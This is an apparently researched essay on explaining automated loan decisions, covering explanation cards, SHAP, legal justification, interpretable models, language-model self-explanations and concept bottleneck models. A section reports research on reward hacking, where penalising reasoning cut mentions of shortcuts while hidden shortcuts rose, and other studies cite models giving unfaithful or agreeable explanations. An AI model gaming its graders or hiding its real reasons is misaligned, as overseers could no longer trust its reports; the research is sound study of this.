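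### Telling people what they may conclude

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise her balance to $14,000. She finds a job that pays $55,000, saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34, when her balance has reached $14,000. The bank's advice was true for a 32-year-old earning $50,000, but her age and income have changed, and a complex model may refuse her again.

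An explanation card adds the limits of the advice. The researchers made one for a decision tree trained on German credit records, in which the amounts are still in Deutschmarks. The customer learns that she should open a savings account and put at least 100 DM in it. The card adds that:

- the advice holds as long as she saves more than 100 DM and does not open a current account;
- her housing and any other loans make no difference;
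- a change of job, or in the number of people who depend on her, could alter the result.

Without the card, she might have opened a current account along with the savings account and lost the loan. The condition also looks odd, so a customer who sees it may reasonably ask why the bank cares.

The researchers designed another card for doctors who use SHAP. For a model that predicts heart disease, the SHAP value for age is −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and about zero for a 53-year-old. A doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the younger patient were older. But in one of their examples, the predicted risk falls when only age increases, even though the SHAP values for age rise. Changing the patient's age can also change the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, and a chart of the values for age doesn't show those changes.

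To check whether the doctor can read the chart as an approximate guide to the effect of age, the program varies the ages of the patient and the 50 most similar patients, and records the largest and smallest changes in the predictions. She can read it this way if the two are close together, but if they are far apart, the card displays a warning not to.

The cards are promising because they turn a vague caution into something a bank can calculate. The useful part of a card comes from testing the model directly, much as Bordt and colleagues would have expected, and the bank has to run many extra cases to do this. Günther and colleagues (2026) have not yet tested whether customers understand the cards, and a dishonest bank could still choose which explanation to put on one. Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg co-wrote both recent papers and the 2022 one. Anyone can check the proofs, but the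 broader case would be stronger if unconnected groups ran tests on models that lenders actually use.

Günther and colleagues (2025) cite a 2026 paper by Hwang and colleagues on the instability of SHAP, and another by Freiesleben, Meding and König, who found that post-hoc explanations are not enough to contest an algorithmic decision.

### An explanation is not a justification

Even if the bank overcame all these problems, Górski would still want the legal justification that he considers part of the right to explanation. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and the argument that connects them. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should not be able to justify its decision merely by citing the score.

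He therefore wants the bank to give the facts it relied on, the legal and contractual provisions that applied, and a chain of reasoning that both the customer and a supervisor could follow. He also points out that developers designed these methods mainly for their own use. In earlier studies by Górski and colleagues, lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of such methods, which included passages of text with the influential words marked.

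*An Uninterpretable Right* criticizes rights to explanation more broadly, describing them as reassuring but misleading because legal and machine reasoning do not match. The title of a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber likewise refers to a "translation gap" between law and explainable AI. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) tries to bridge that gap. A legal expert translated the AI Act's demands into properties of explanation methods, such as faithfulness, robustness and low complexity, and the paper ranks methods by how well they meet them. The ranking helps a company choose a method, but a decision made for an unlawful reason remains unlawful even if the explanation is faithful and simple.

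Górski is right that a customer cannot contest a decision without knowing what the bank considers its grounds to be. But a justification without a faithful explanation is dangerous, because a lawyer who has never looked at the model could write a persuasive case for refusing almost anyone with high debts, even if the model refused this customer because of garden centres. The legal criticism therefore adds a duty to justify decisions, but the bank still needs methods that can identify what drove a decision before it can argue that the decision was lawful.

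### Where post-hoc methods work well

Counterfactuals can be trusted more than the other methods, at least when their claims are modest. "You would have got the loan at £45,000, with everything else the same" is true or false, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running one application. Many counterfactuals may be true of the same decision, but the customer can narrow the choice by asking about the changes that interest her. Wachter and colleagues were right that a company can provide such statements without disclosing how its model works. The customer would be wrong, however, to treat one as a promise about what would happen in other circumstances.

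Post-hoc methods also suit people investigating their own model. If LIME suggests that a medical system is relying on the hospital's name, a developer can change the name, see whether the prediction changes, and fix the fault. If the suggestion is wrong, she has lost an hour, and she has no reason to mislead herself. Bordt and colleagues and Günther and colleagues (2025) both accept this use. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a review of how development teams build and run models, covers explanation methods at every stage from handling data to deployment.

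An agreed baseline removes one of the main choices open to whoever produces the explanation. If a regulator required all lenders to use the same version of SHAP and to compare refused customers with those who barely passed, a bank could no longer compare them with all applicants when that gave a more convenient answer. A second analyst with the same model and data could also reproduce the figures. The bank would still choose its model, and the regulator would still have to justify the comparison, because it determines what the figures measure.

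### Models that need no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Cynthia Rudin called for an end to post-hoc explanations of important decisions because they can be "misleading and often wrong". She would instead use models simple enough to read directly, such as a short table of points or a small decision tree. The bank could then read the reasons for the refusal from the calculation that produced it, so the explanation could not differ from the model.

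The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Bordt and colleagues ran tests that include two relevant comparisons, though they did not design the tests to settle this question.

| Task | Simpler model | More complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting credit risk | 74% (logistic regression) | 76% (gradient boosted tree) |
| Predicting whether diabetes will progress | 71% (linear regression) | 74% (random forest) |

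The differences are small and come from small datasets, so they may partly reflect chance. Two percentage points could also be worth a lot of money to a lender with millions of customers. Still, a lender that claims to need an opaque model should be able to show how much accuracy it would lose with a simple one.

Górski cites research which found that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, and says this matches his experience. The banks in that research wanted interpretable models mainly to help their staff improve them. Customers do not necessarily benefit, because a bank whose model is a readable table of points can still send them a vague letter about its decision.

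Simple models also have limits. A customer can't read a weighted sum of 300 spending details, even if a statistician would call it simple. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where the two sides had opposed interests. A bank can still choose among several simple models of similar accuracy and pick the one whose table would embarrass it least.

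For the 61-year-old applicant, a short table would be a clear improvement. If it took eight points off for spending at garden centres, she could see the entry, ask the bank to justify it and work out whether she would have got the loan without it. She would still need figures on other customers' ages to find out whether the entry counted mostly against older people.

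## Can a language model simply be asked why?

Unlike a table of points, a language model can answer questions. If the bank had used one to read the 61-year-old applicant's file, she could have asked whether her age had counted against her, and then whether the garden centres had, and got a fluent answer each time. Doshi-Velez and colleagues expected in 2017 that an AI system could not refine its explanation afterwards without more training data. Taken literally, that is no longer true. A court would still need to know whether the answers are evidence of what caused the refusal.

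A language model might be used to explain a decision that another system made. If a bank put a chatbot in front of an ordinary scoring model, for example, the chatbot would have only the information the bank gave it about the score. Arunkumar studied explanations of this kind, in which a language model describes a decision made by separate rules. A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. Self-explanations seem more promising as evidence, because the same system produced both the answer and the account.

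### Two outputs from one model

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating a likely next piece of text from all the text so far. To decide on a loan, it takes the bank's instructions and the customer's file and produces "refuse". To explain the refusal, it does a separate calculation from the instructions, the file, the word "refuse" and the customer's question. If both happen in one conversation, the model can use some of its internal state from the decision, but it doesn't have to. It has also learned from a vast amount of human writing what reasons for refusing a loan usually look like. It can therefore give plausible reasons whether or not it uses that state, much as the shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings.

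*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking a model to explain itself can change the decision, so a bank that asks for reasons only after a complaint may get an account of a slightly different process. The paper also notes that models tend to agree with whoever is asking. If an applicant writes "You refused me because I'm old, didn't you?", the model may therefore say yes, but its answer would not be reliable evidence that age was the reason.

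An explanation can be unfaithful because it omits a factor that affected the decision, because it cites one that did not, or both. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls the first fault incompleteness and the second unsoundness. In its example, a model compares two applicants for a nursing job, a compassionate and highly intelligent man of 54 and a woman of 26 who enjoys helping people and is good at solving problems. The model gives the woman a 74% chance of being the better qualified. Suppose it explains this by her problem-solving skills. If swapping the two ages changes the percentages, the explanation is incomplete. If deleting the mention of her problem-solving skills leaves the percentages unchanged, it is unsound.

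### Early tests with hidden hints

Researchers first demonstrated the problem by adding something to the prompt that would influence a model's answer, then checking whether the model mentioned it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their written reasoning gave other arguments for the choice. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) extended this work to models that write out their working before they answer, and found that the working doesn't always reveal what influenced the answer.

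These tests showed that a model's reasoning can be unfaithful, but they are less useful now because newer models increasingly ignore the hints. If a hint does not affect the answer, the model has no influence to disclose, and the test cannot show whether its other explanations are faithful. A test for current models has to work on ordinary decisions.

### Does an explanation help anyone predict the next decision?

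Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven public datasets on health, business and ethics, and included whether a patient has heart disease and whether an employee will soon leave.

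1. A model receives a case, described in a few sentences, and gives an answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers pick a second case that differs from the first in one or two details. In six of the datasets it is another real record, which avoids the odd mixtures that LIME and SHAP rely on.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees both cases and the answer to the first. It predicts the answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it.
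4. The first model answers the second case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The researchers did this for 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each dataset, and averaged the results over five predictors. They then calculated the normalized simulatability gain (NSG), the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

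If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.30. Out of every 100 predictions, 30 are wrong without the explanations and 21 are wrong with them, so the explanations remove 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with scores from 11% to 37%. The table shows five of the models. Its last column gives the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, because all five predictors were wrong after reading them.

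| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

This is good evidence that self-explanations contain real information. But the result is modest for anyone who wants to rely on a single letter, because a predictor who had read the explanation still got about one case in five wrong. Randomness accounts for only a small part of these errors. A predictor who knew Gemma 3 27B's most common answer to every question would score 91%, compared with 35% with its explanations.

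How much explanations help also depends on the reader. Without explanations, the predictors often expected an answer to change when it did not, and explanations partly corrected this mistake. The two strongest predictors made it less often. Explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three, so an experienced examiner might gain even less.

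Scores varied widely between subjects. Explanations scored 43% on diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, where explanations from some of the smaller models were worse than none (Gemma 3 12B scored −30%). In a side experiment on questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, the two models tested scored 9% and 3%. Self-explanations may therefore be least informative for complaints about discrimination.

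The experiments date from January 2026, so they don't include the strongest current models. The study gives little reason to assume that newer models explain themselves better, though they may. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, and to some extent within Gemma 3, but the commercial models showed no clear trend, and having them reason for longer made little difference.

For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation written for a customer was a better guide than the model's raw working, although one might expect the raw working to be more honest. The raw working was more than five times as long, which may have made the useful parts harder to find.

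### What a model knows about itself

An explanation might help a predictor merely because it is sensible. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in her thirties would leave her company. She had a degree, an entry-level job in sales and a low salary, and had been there for less than three years. GPT-5.2 put the most weight on her short time at the company, and Sonnet 4.5 on the low salary and junior post for someone of her age and education. In the second case, she had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave.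 All five predictors got the models' second answers right when they read each model's own explanation, and wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Self-explanations had an advantage even in the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out any working to consult. But outside explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain that self-explanations did. Most of what an observer learns from a self-explanation is therefore what any capable model would have guessed from the case and the answer. Nisbett and Wilson similarly found that outsiders could often guess the reasons people gave.

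This is mildly encouraging for a bank whose decisions come from a scoring model. A separate language model that can see the file and the result may explain a decision almost as well as the decision-maker could, although the study compared language models only with each other.

### Explanations that point the wrong way

Between 5% and 15% of self-explanations were highly misleading. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Claude Opus 4.5's explanation cited a principle of "not taking active measures to cause direct harm", and GPT-5.2's was that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving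 would kill four men, both models chose to swerve.

Both answers fit a rule of sparing the women, which neither explanation mentioned, but they cannot both follow from a principle against swerving. A reader who saw only the first explanation would have had no reason to doubt it, because it was coherent and rested on a respectable position in ethics.

In an example closer to a loan decision, which used 1994 census data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman who worked as an executive manager earned more than $50,000 a year. It cited her occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed her to Black and divorced and kept everything else the same, it predicted that she earned less. Its explanation had not mentioned race or marital status. Because the researchers changed both at once, the example does not show which of them mattered. An auditor would need to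 change each separately to find out.

The wider results do not support the conclusion that models hide their prejudices. On the income questions, explanations were no more likely to be highly misleading when race, sex or age changed. In the breast cancer data, the biggest effect came from changing the radiation therapy detail, which made explanations 1.83 times as likely to be highly misleading. Models seem mostly to have trouble describing how they use technical information. However, nobody in these experiments had given them a reason to conceal anything.

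### Asking for the main factors or for a change

American lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, so a lender might ask its model to list them. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested such lists at BNY, an American bank. They gave models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families 100 invented clients, each described by 18 details such as age, assets and goals. The models had to match each client with one of 13 financial advisers and name the three details that had mattered most.

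They then tested every detail in two ways. A detail's *necessity* is the share of trials in which changing it alone changes the recommended adviser. Its *sufficiency* is the share in which the recommendation stays the same when the model sees only that detail, without the other 17. Both measures are useful because, as Arunkumar points out, changing one factor may reveal nothing when a decision has several independent causes. If high debts and a short job history would each be enough for a refusal, changing either one alone has no effect, so each has a necessity of zero even though both are reasons for the refusal.

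In 58% of the recommendations, whether measured by necessity or sufficiency, the model left out a detail that scored higher than one it named. When the models rated how risky a prompt was, the figures were 26% for necessity and 9% for sufficiency. These rates probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Pawar and colleagues ran each test only three times, so chance could push one detail slightly above another, and they counted a small difference as much as a large one. Still, a lender that copied the three factors into a refusal letter could not assume that they were the principal reasons.

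For GPT-5.4 on the adviser task, the rate of such omissions by the sufficiency measure fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% with the most reasoning. The model's ranking of its three factors did not improve as steadily.

An advantage of asking a model "What would have changed your answer?" is that one more run can check the reply. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. In one task, each model classified a film review as positive or negative, tried to reverse that classification by editing the review as little as possible, and then classified the edited version. The faithfulness score was the share of edits that reversed the classification. In the other task, the models classified the logical relationship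 between two sentences.

Faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. That pace cannot continue for long, since the score cannot exceed 100%. Sorting film reviews is also much simpler than assessing a borrower. Still, the result suggests that capable models can often identify a change that would affect their answers.

The wording of the request also mattered. When the researchers asked the model to identify the key reasons for its verdict before editing, the edits were smaller and more closely matched the passages that human readers had marked as important, but they reversed the verdict less often. A bank that makes its model fill in a form with approved headings could likewise get letters that look better to a reviewer but describe the decision less accurately. Kalyvas and colleagues got the most faithful edits overall by keeping the verdict and the request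 for an edit in one conversation.

### What happens when someone penalises the wording

Nothing in these studies rewarded the models for leaving a factor out of their explanations. But a company that faces lawsuits has a reason to omit some factors, and its model can learn to omit them without anyone intending it.

Google analysed one of its existing training runs to estimate this effect. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, discuss the run, in which a penalty for shortcuts also fell on the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means a trick that earns a good grade without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. A program might, for instance, detect that it is being tested and print the expected result. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's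 Shortform*, quotes:

| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in its solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by a quarter. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was hidden during grading, the amount of such wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run with the penalty was small and separate from any model Google released.

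Suppose a bank trains its model to write refusal letters and has lawyers grade them. The lawyers mark down any letter that mentions spending typical of older people, because such letters lead to claims. Over time the model stops mentioning this spending, but money spent at garden centres affects its decisions as much as before, since nobody has graded those. Training the model to avoid complaints could have the same effect, because vague and flattering reasons probably annoy fewer customers than accurate ones. Nobody at the bank would have asked for a false letter in either case, and the staff might believe the letters.

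Google's figures come from reasoning on training tasks, so they do not predict how often a lender's letters would omit a factor. But the same mechanism should apply to the letters, because in both cases the training changes what the model writes without correcting what it does. Training can have this effect without targeting particular words. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat on tasks while their reasoning described an honest attempt. This happened when the training included a standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model, perhaps because the original model seldom wrote about cheating.

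A lender has to check that its letters are lawful and clear, so it cannot leave them ungraded. But it could grade them against reruns of the decision, so that a letter loses marks for being wrong and not for being awkward. Researchers are actively studying how to train models to explain their own decisions accurately in this way.

### From an answer to a test

A court gives weight to a loan officer's testimony partly because she was there, may remember what she thought, and risks punishment if she lies. None of this applies to a language model. In a new conversation it has no memory of refusing the loan, and it reads the file and the decision much as a stranger would. If the bank has since switched to a newer version, the answer comes from a different model and is at best an informed guess. A court should therefore not accept such an answer as proof of why the bank refused someone, whichever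 side it favours.

The answers are much more useful as suggestions of what to test. If the bank had used a language model to decide on the 61-year-old's loan, an investigator could proceed like this:

1. She asks the model why it refused the loan, in several separate conversations and in neutral words, without revealing what the applicant suspects.
2. She asks which entries in the file might indicate a customer's age. Suppose that the model lists the garden centres, a travel card and a magazine subscription.
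3. She removes each of these from the file, separately and together, and runs every version many times, along with the original.
4. She also changes some entries that no answer mentioned, since models often leave out factors that matter.

If the model refuses the original file in 19 out of 20 runs but refuses the version without garden centres in only 6, the reruns are strong evidence that the garden centres mattered, even if the model denied it in every conversation. If it still refuses the altered file 18 times, the reruns indicate that the suggestion was probably wrong, and the investigator has lost little time.

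A model's admission that a factor influenced its decision is more useful than a denial, because it identifies a possible influence to test. A denial such as "Your age played no part" offers no such lead, and it is also the answer a careful company would most like its model to give. A regulator should be especially wary of a lender that offers many such denials as proof that it does not discriminate.

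Language models weaken one part of the Harvard argument. Unlike the bank's scoring system, a language model has a lot of general knowledge from its training, so it can suggest a proxy for a factor that nobody planned for, even one as unusual as three months spent caring for a sister abroad. It can also do this for another system's decisions, so a bank with an ordinary scoring model could use a language model to draw up a list of tests, although it still cannot supply the customers' missing ages.

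The applicant can ask the questions herself, but she cannot rerun the bank's model. She can best use the answers to tell a regulator or court which reruns it should order.

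## What training data would make later explanations possible?

The 61-year-old applicant can ask for her refused application to be rerun, but not with a different age, because her age is not in the file. The bank could have prepared for her question while building the system by labelling its training files with the factors people care about, keeping customers' ages in a separate table, or training its model on accurate accounts of the model's own decisions.

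### Building the decision out of named concepts

A developer can use concept labels to build a separate explanation system, or can build the concepts into the model that makes the decision. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a general way to do the latter. The model first turns the raw input *x* into estimates of a fixed list of named concepts, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), then calculates the decision from those estimates alone, *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*). The bank's version might turn several hundred spending details into "steady job: 0.2", "rising debts: 0.7" and "gambling: 0.0", and decide from these numbers.

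Because everything passes through the list, a person can correct one entry and recalculate the decision. Suppose the applicant scored 0.2 for a steady job because her employer pays her at irregular intervals. A loan officer who has seen her contract can change the score to 1. If the refusal then becomes an approval, the wrong estimate was decisive. With an ordinary model, an auditor would have to rewrite dozens of spending entries to run the same test.

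The correction changes only the model's estimate. If the applicant actually moved to a steadier job, her spending would change too, and the estimates of other concepts might also change.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two sets of images. In one, of 36,369 knee X-rays, the model graded arthritis on a four-level scale using ten features that radiologists had assessed, such as bone spurs. In the other, of 11,788 photographs, it identified 200 species of bird using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

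| Task | Ordinary model | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Arthritis: typical error, on a scale from 0 to 3 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Birds: share misidentified | 17.5% | 19.9% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays and reduced it slightly on the birds. When the researchers replaced two of the ten estimates for each X-ray with the radiologists' readings, the typical error fell to about 0.3. These were small image models by today's standards, and the accuracy lost by using named concepts varies a lot with the task. *Chat-CBM* (2025) still calls the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy well known, and adds that the limitations are worse in versions built without human labels.

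The 2020 experiments also show that probing a network for concepts after training is less accurate than training it to use them from the start. Koh and colleagues trained probes to find the same concepts in an ordinary network. On the X-rays, the probes' estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' assessments, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck model. On the birds, the probes got 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck model. A bank that adds a probe after a complaint may therefore recover much of what it wants to know, but even an accurate probe does not give it a way to change one concept without affecting the others.

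The main burden is labelling. Ten assessments for each of 36,369 X-rays come to more than 360,000. Labels can also be unreliable. The bird labels contained many errors, so the researchers took a majority vote and gave every member of a species the same attributes. A bank can't clean up its labels that way, because two customers who both default may have different employment histories. Good labels can offset some of this work by reducing the amount of training data needed. On the X-rays, one version of the bottleneck model matched the ordinary model with only about a quarter of the training data.

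### Information that gets past the names

The number for a named concept can also carry other information. Suppose the bank's model learns to give customers with steady jobs 0.90 if they spend like younger people and 0.86 if they spend like older ones. Both figures would be read as "has a steady job". If *f* then refuses anyone below 0.88, the explanation will cite employment when the deciding factor was a proxy for age. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training that rewards accurate decisions also rewards putting any useful detail into the number.

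*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) makes this its main criticism of the design and proposes an extra training term that penalises each component for holding information beyond its own concept. A simpler precaution is to train *f* on the true labels instead of the model's estimates, so that it cannot learn a code hidden in the estimates' stray decimals. Koh and colleagues tried this too, and the share of misidentified birds rose to 24%.

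An auditor can test whether a model's concept estimates match the concepts they are named after by correcting the estimates and checking whether the decisions improve. Koh and colleagues trained one X-ray model with too little weight on predicting the concepts accurately. Replacing its estimates with the radiologists' readings made its grades slightly worse, a sign that the estimates no longer represented the named concepts.

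If the list of concepts is incomplete, a developer may also add a side channel that carries other details straight from the input to the decision. This improves accuracy, but correcting "steady job" no longer shows the full effect of employment, because the side channel may carry some of the same information. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a design that trains the channel to discard any information the named concepts already cover. In the bank's system, the channel would then hold only factors that nobody had named, probably including the garden centres.

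A side channel doesn't reliably make up for a missing concept either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested several designs on a task about robots, with foot shape left off the list of concepts. Three of the designs had a side channel that let extra information through, so they could in principle have recovered the foot shape. Even when every listed concept was corrected, none of the three was more accurate than an ordinary network. One had encoded the foot shape but made little use of it.

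### Getting labels from a language model

Li and Huai (2026) write in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* that the cost of expert labelling has kept concept bottleneck models out of wide use. Language models can replace the experts. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier system, the Text Bottleneck Model, in which GPT-4 identifies the concepts in a text without human labels. Such labels can be wrong, so Li and Huai calculate how uncertain each one is and account for that in training.

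The evidence on machine-made concepts is mixed. In *Measuring What Matters*, correcting the concepts on an automatically generated list sometimes made a model less accurate, which hardly ever happened with better lists. But in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), nudging the model towards the concepts labelled as present raised its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, from 81.7% to 87.1%. The change fixed 41% of the model's mistakes and altered fewer than 3% of its correct answers.

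Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, took machine labelling much further. Their company, Guide Labs, built a language model called Steerling-8B with more than 33,000 named concepts inside it. To get the names, they:

1. split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages;
2. had a language model tag each passage, which produced about 500 million tags;
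3. grouped the tags and removed duplicates to get the list of concepts;
4. trained another model to find those concepts in any text, and ran it over more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data.

A language model gives every possible next word a score. In Steerling-8B, that score is an exact sum:

score of a word = contributions of all the named concepts + a remainder

If the score for "refuse" were 10, then 4 might come from debt, 2 from low income, 1 from gardening and 3 from the remainder. The explanation would then not attribute 30% of the score to any named factor. A model could put nearly all of the score into the remainder and the sum would still be exact, so Madsen and colleagues penalise this in training. A regulator who wants to rely on such a model should ask how large the remainder was in the decision at issue.

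The training also avoids a weakness of removal tests on most models, which is that an investigator who blanks out an entry gives the model an unfamiliar kind of document. This model was trained to fill in hidden words, so its training included a great many texts with gaps.

Using named concepts seems to have fairly small drawbacks. They take up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the model scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The labels are loose, however. The researchers counted a label as successful if it scored at least 2 out of 5 for relevance, meaning the concept was at least minimally present in the passage. That standard is reasonable for teaching a model a broad vocabulary but far too low for evidence about a customer. A concept such as "retirement" would also mark text *about* retirement, and a customer's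 file can mention a pension adviser even if the customer hasn't retired.

### Recording what the bank may not use

Age and race pose a different difficulty, because the law often requires a bank to ignore them. But a bank that never records age can hardly show that its model has not used a proxy for it. If the bank had recorded ages, an analyst could compare refusals among older and younger customers with similar incomes and debts, find the spending entries that differ most between the two groups, and rerun the decisions without those entries. Otherwise, she would have to infer which customers are older.

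The Harvard group therefore argued that the law must let companies collect protected attributes, such as race, but must restrict their use to checking the AI system. Without that restriction, the group warned, a company might prove that its system ignored race while an employee looked up the applicant's race and combined it with the system's recommendation.

A bank does not need to ask every applicant for this information. Suppose it refuses 30% of older applicants and 20% of younger ones. With 50 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap that size. With 400 in each, the gap is more than three times its standard error, the usual measure of random variation, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Smaller gaps take much more data to detect. A difference between 21% and 19% would require about 3,200 people in each group, and a small lender may never get that many applicants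 from a particular minority. People who volunteer the information may also differ from those who decline.

Regulation B generally bars American lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. However, lenders must request some of this information for loans to buy or refinance a main home, so that regulators can monitor them. A lender may also ask in order to test itself for discrimination. The lender must then tell applicants that they don't have to answer, that the purpose is to monitor compliance, and that it may not hold their answer, or a refusal to answer, against them. If the lender corrects any likely violation it finds, the test results are privileged. The privilege encourages lenders to test themselves, but it generally prevents refused applicants from obtaining the results.

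Regulation B has separate rules for age. An American lender may ask for an applicant's age and use it in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as the system does not count age against anyone 62 or over. The applicant is 61, so an American bank could have scored her age openly. The regulation therefore lets a lender keep the age data needed to check for proxies. But the lender might prefer not to create evidence against itself, and it has less reason to check now that the regulation no longer contains the effects test.

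European law also treats the two attributes differently. The GDPR puts racial or ethnic origin, health, religion and several other matters, but not age, in "special categories" that organisations may process only in limited circumstances. A European bank that already holds dates of birth needs a lawful basis for comparing refusals by age, but it does not have to meet the extra conditions for special categories.

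For race it does. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process special categories, exceptionally, to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment added Article 4a, which covers the same ground and goes further. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, the permission now extends to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A bank that buys its scoring model could therefore use it too. DLA Piper lists the safeguards for high-risk systems, all of which must be met:

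- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job;
- technical limits prevent the company from reusing the data for something else;
- the company uses up-to-date security, including pseudonyms in place of names;
- the company controls and documents access;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended;
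- its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

In a joint opinion of January 2026, EU data protection authorities objected to the breadth of the Commission's original proposal. They wanted such processing to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope, the National Law Review reports. Mondaq quotes their wider concern that simplifying the AI Act must not lower the protection of personal data. A customer may reasonably object to her bank holding a record of her ethnicity, even to prove that it treats her fairly, because somebody could steal the record or a later management could use it for something else. The objection is much weaker for age, which the bank usually knows anyway.

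Two of the safeguards make later explanations harder. If a bank deletes its data on race after correcting a bias, it cannot use them to answer a customer who complains the following year about a different bias. And if no other party may see the data, an outside specialist cannot check the bank's analysis against them. The bank could keep overall results, such as refusal rates by group, without keeping anyone's race, but it could not use the deleted data to calculate new results when later questions came up.

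Article 4a also permits the collection but does not require it. The AI Act's duty to examine training data for bias does not apply yet, because it is part of the postponed rules on high-risk systems.

### Training a model to report its own reasons

When language models explain their answers, they often leave out factors that affected those answers, and several research groups have tried to correct this through training. The training needs examples of correct explanations, which are hard to get because nobody can look up a model's real reasons. Researchers either plant the reasons themselves or measure them by rerunning the decision.

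Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted them. They invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom chose between two options of some kind. "Macbeth", for example, chose between flats. The options always differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight ω between −100 and 100. Macbeth would choose the flat with the higher total:

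total = ω₁ × (attribute 1) + ω₂ × (attribute 2) + … + ω₅ × (attribute 5)

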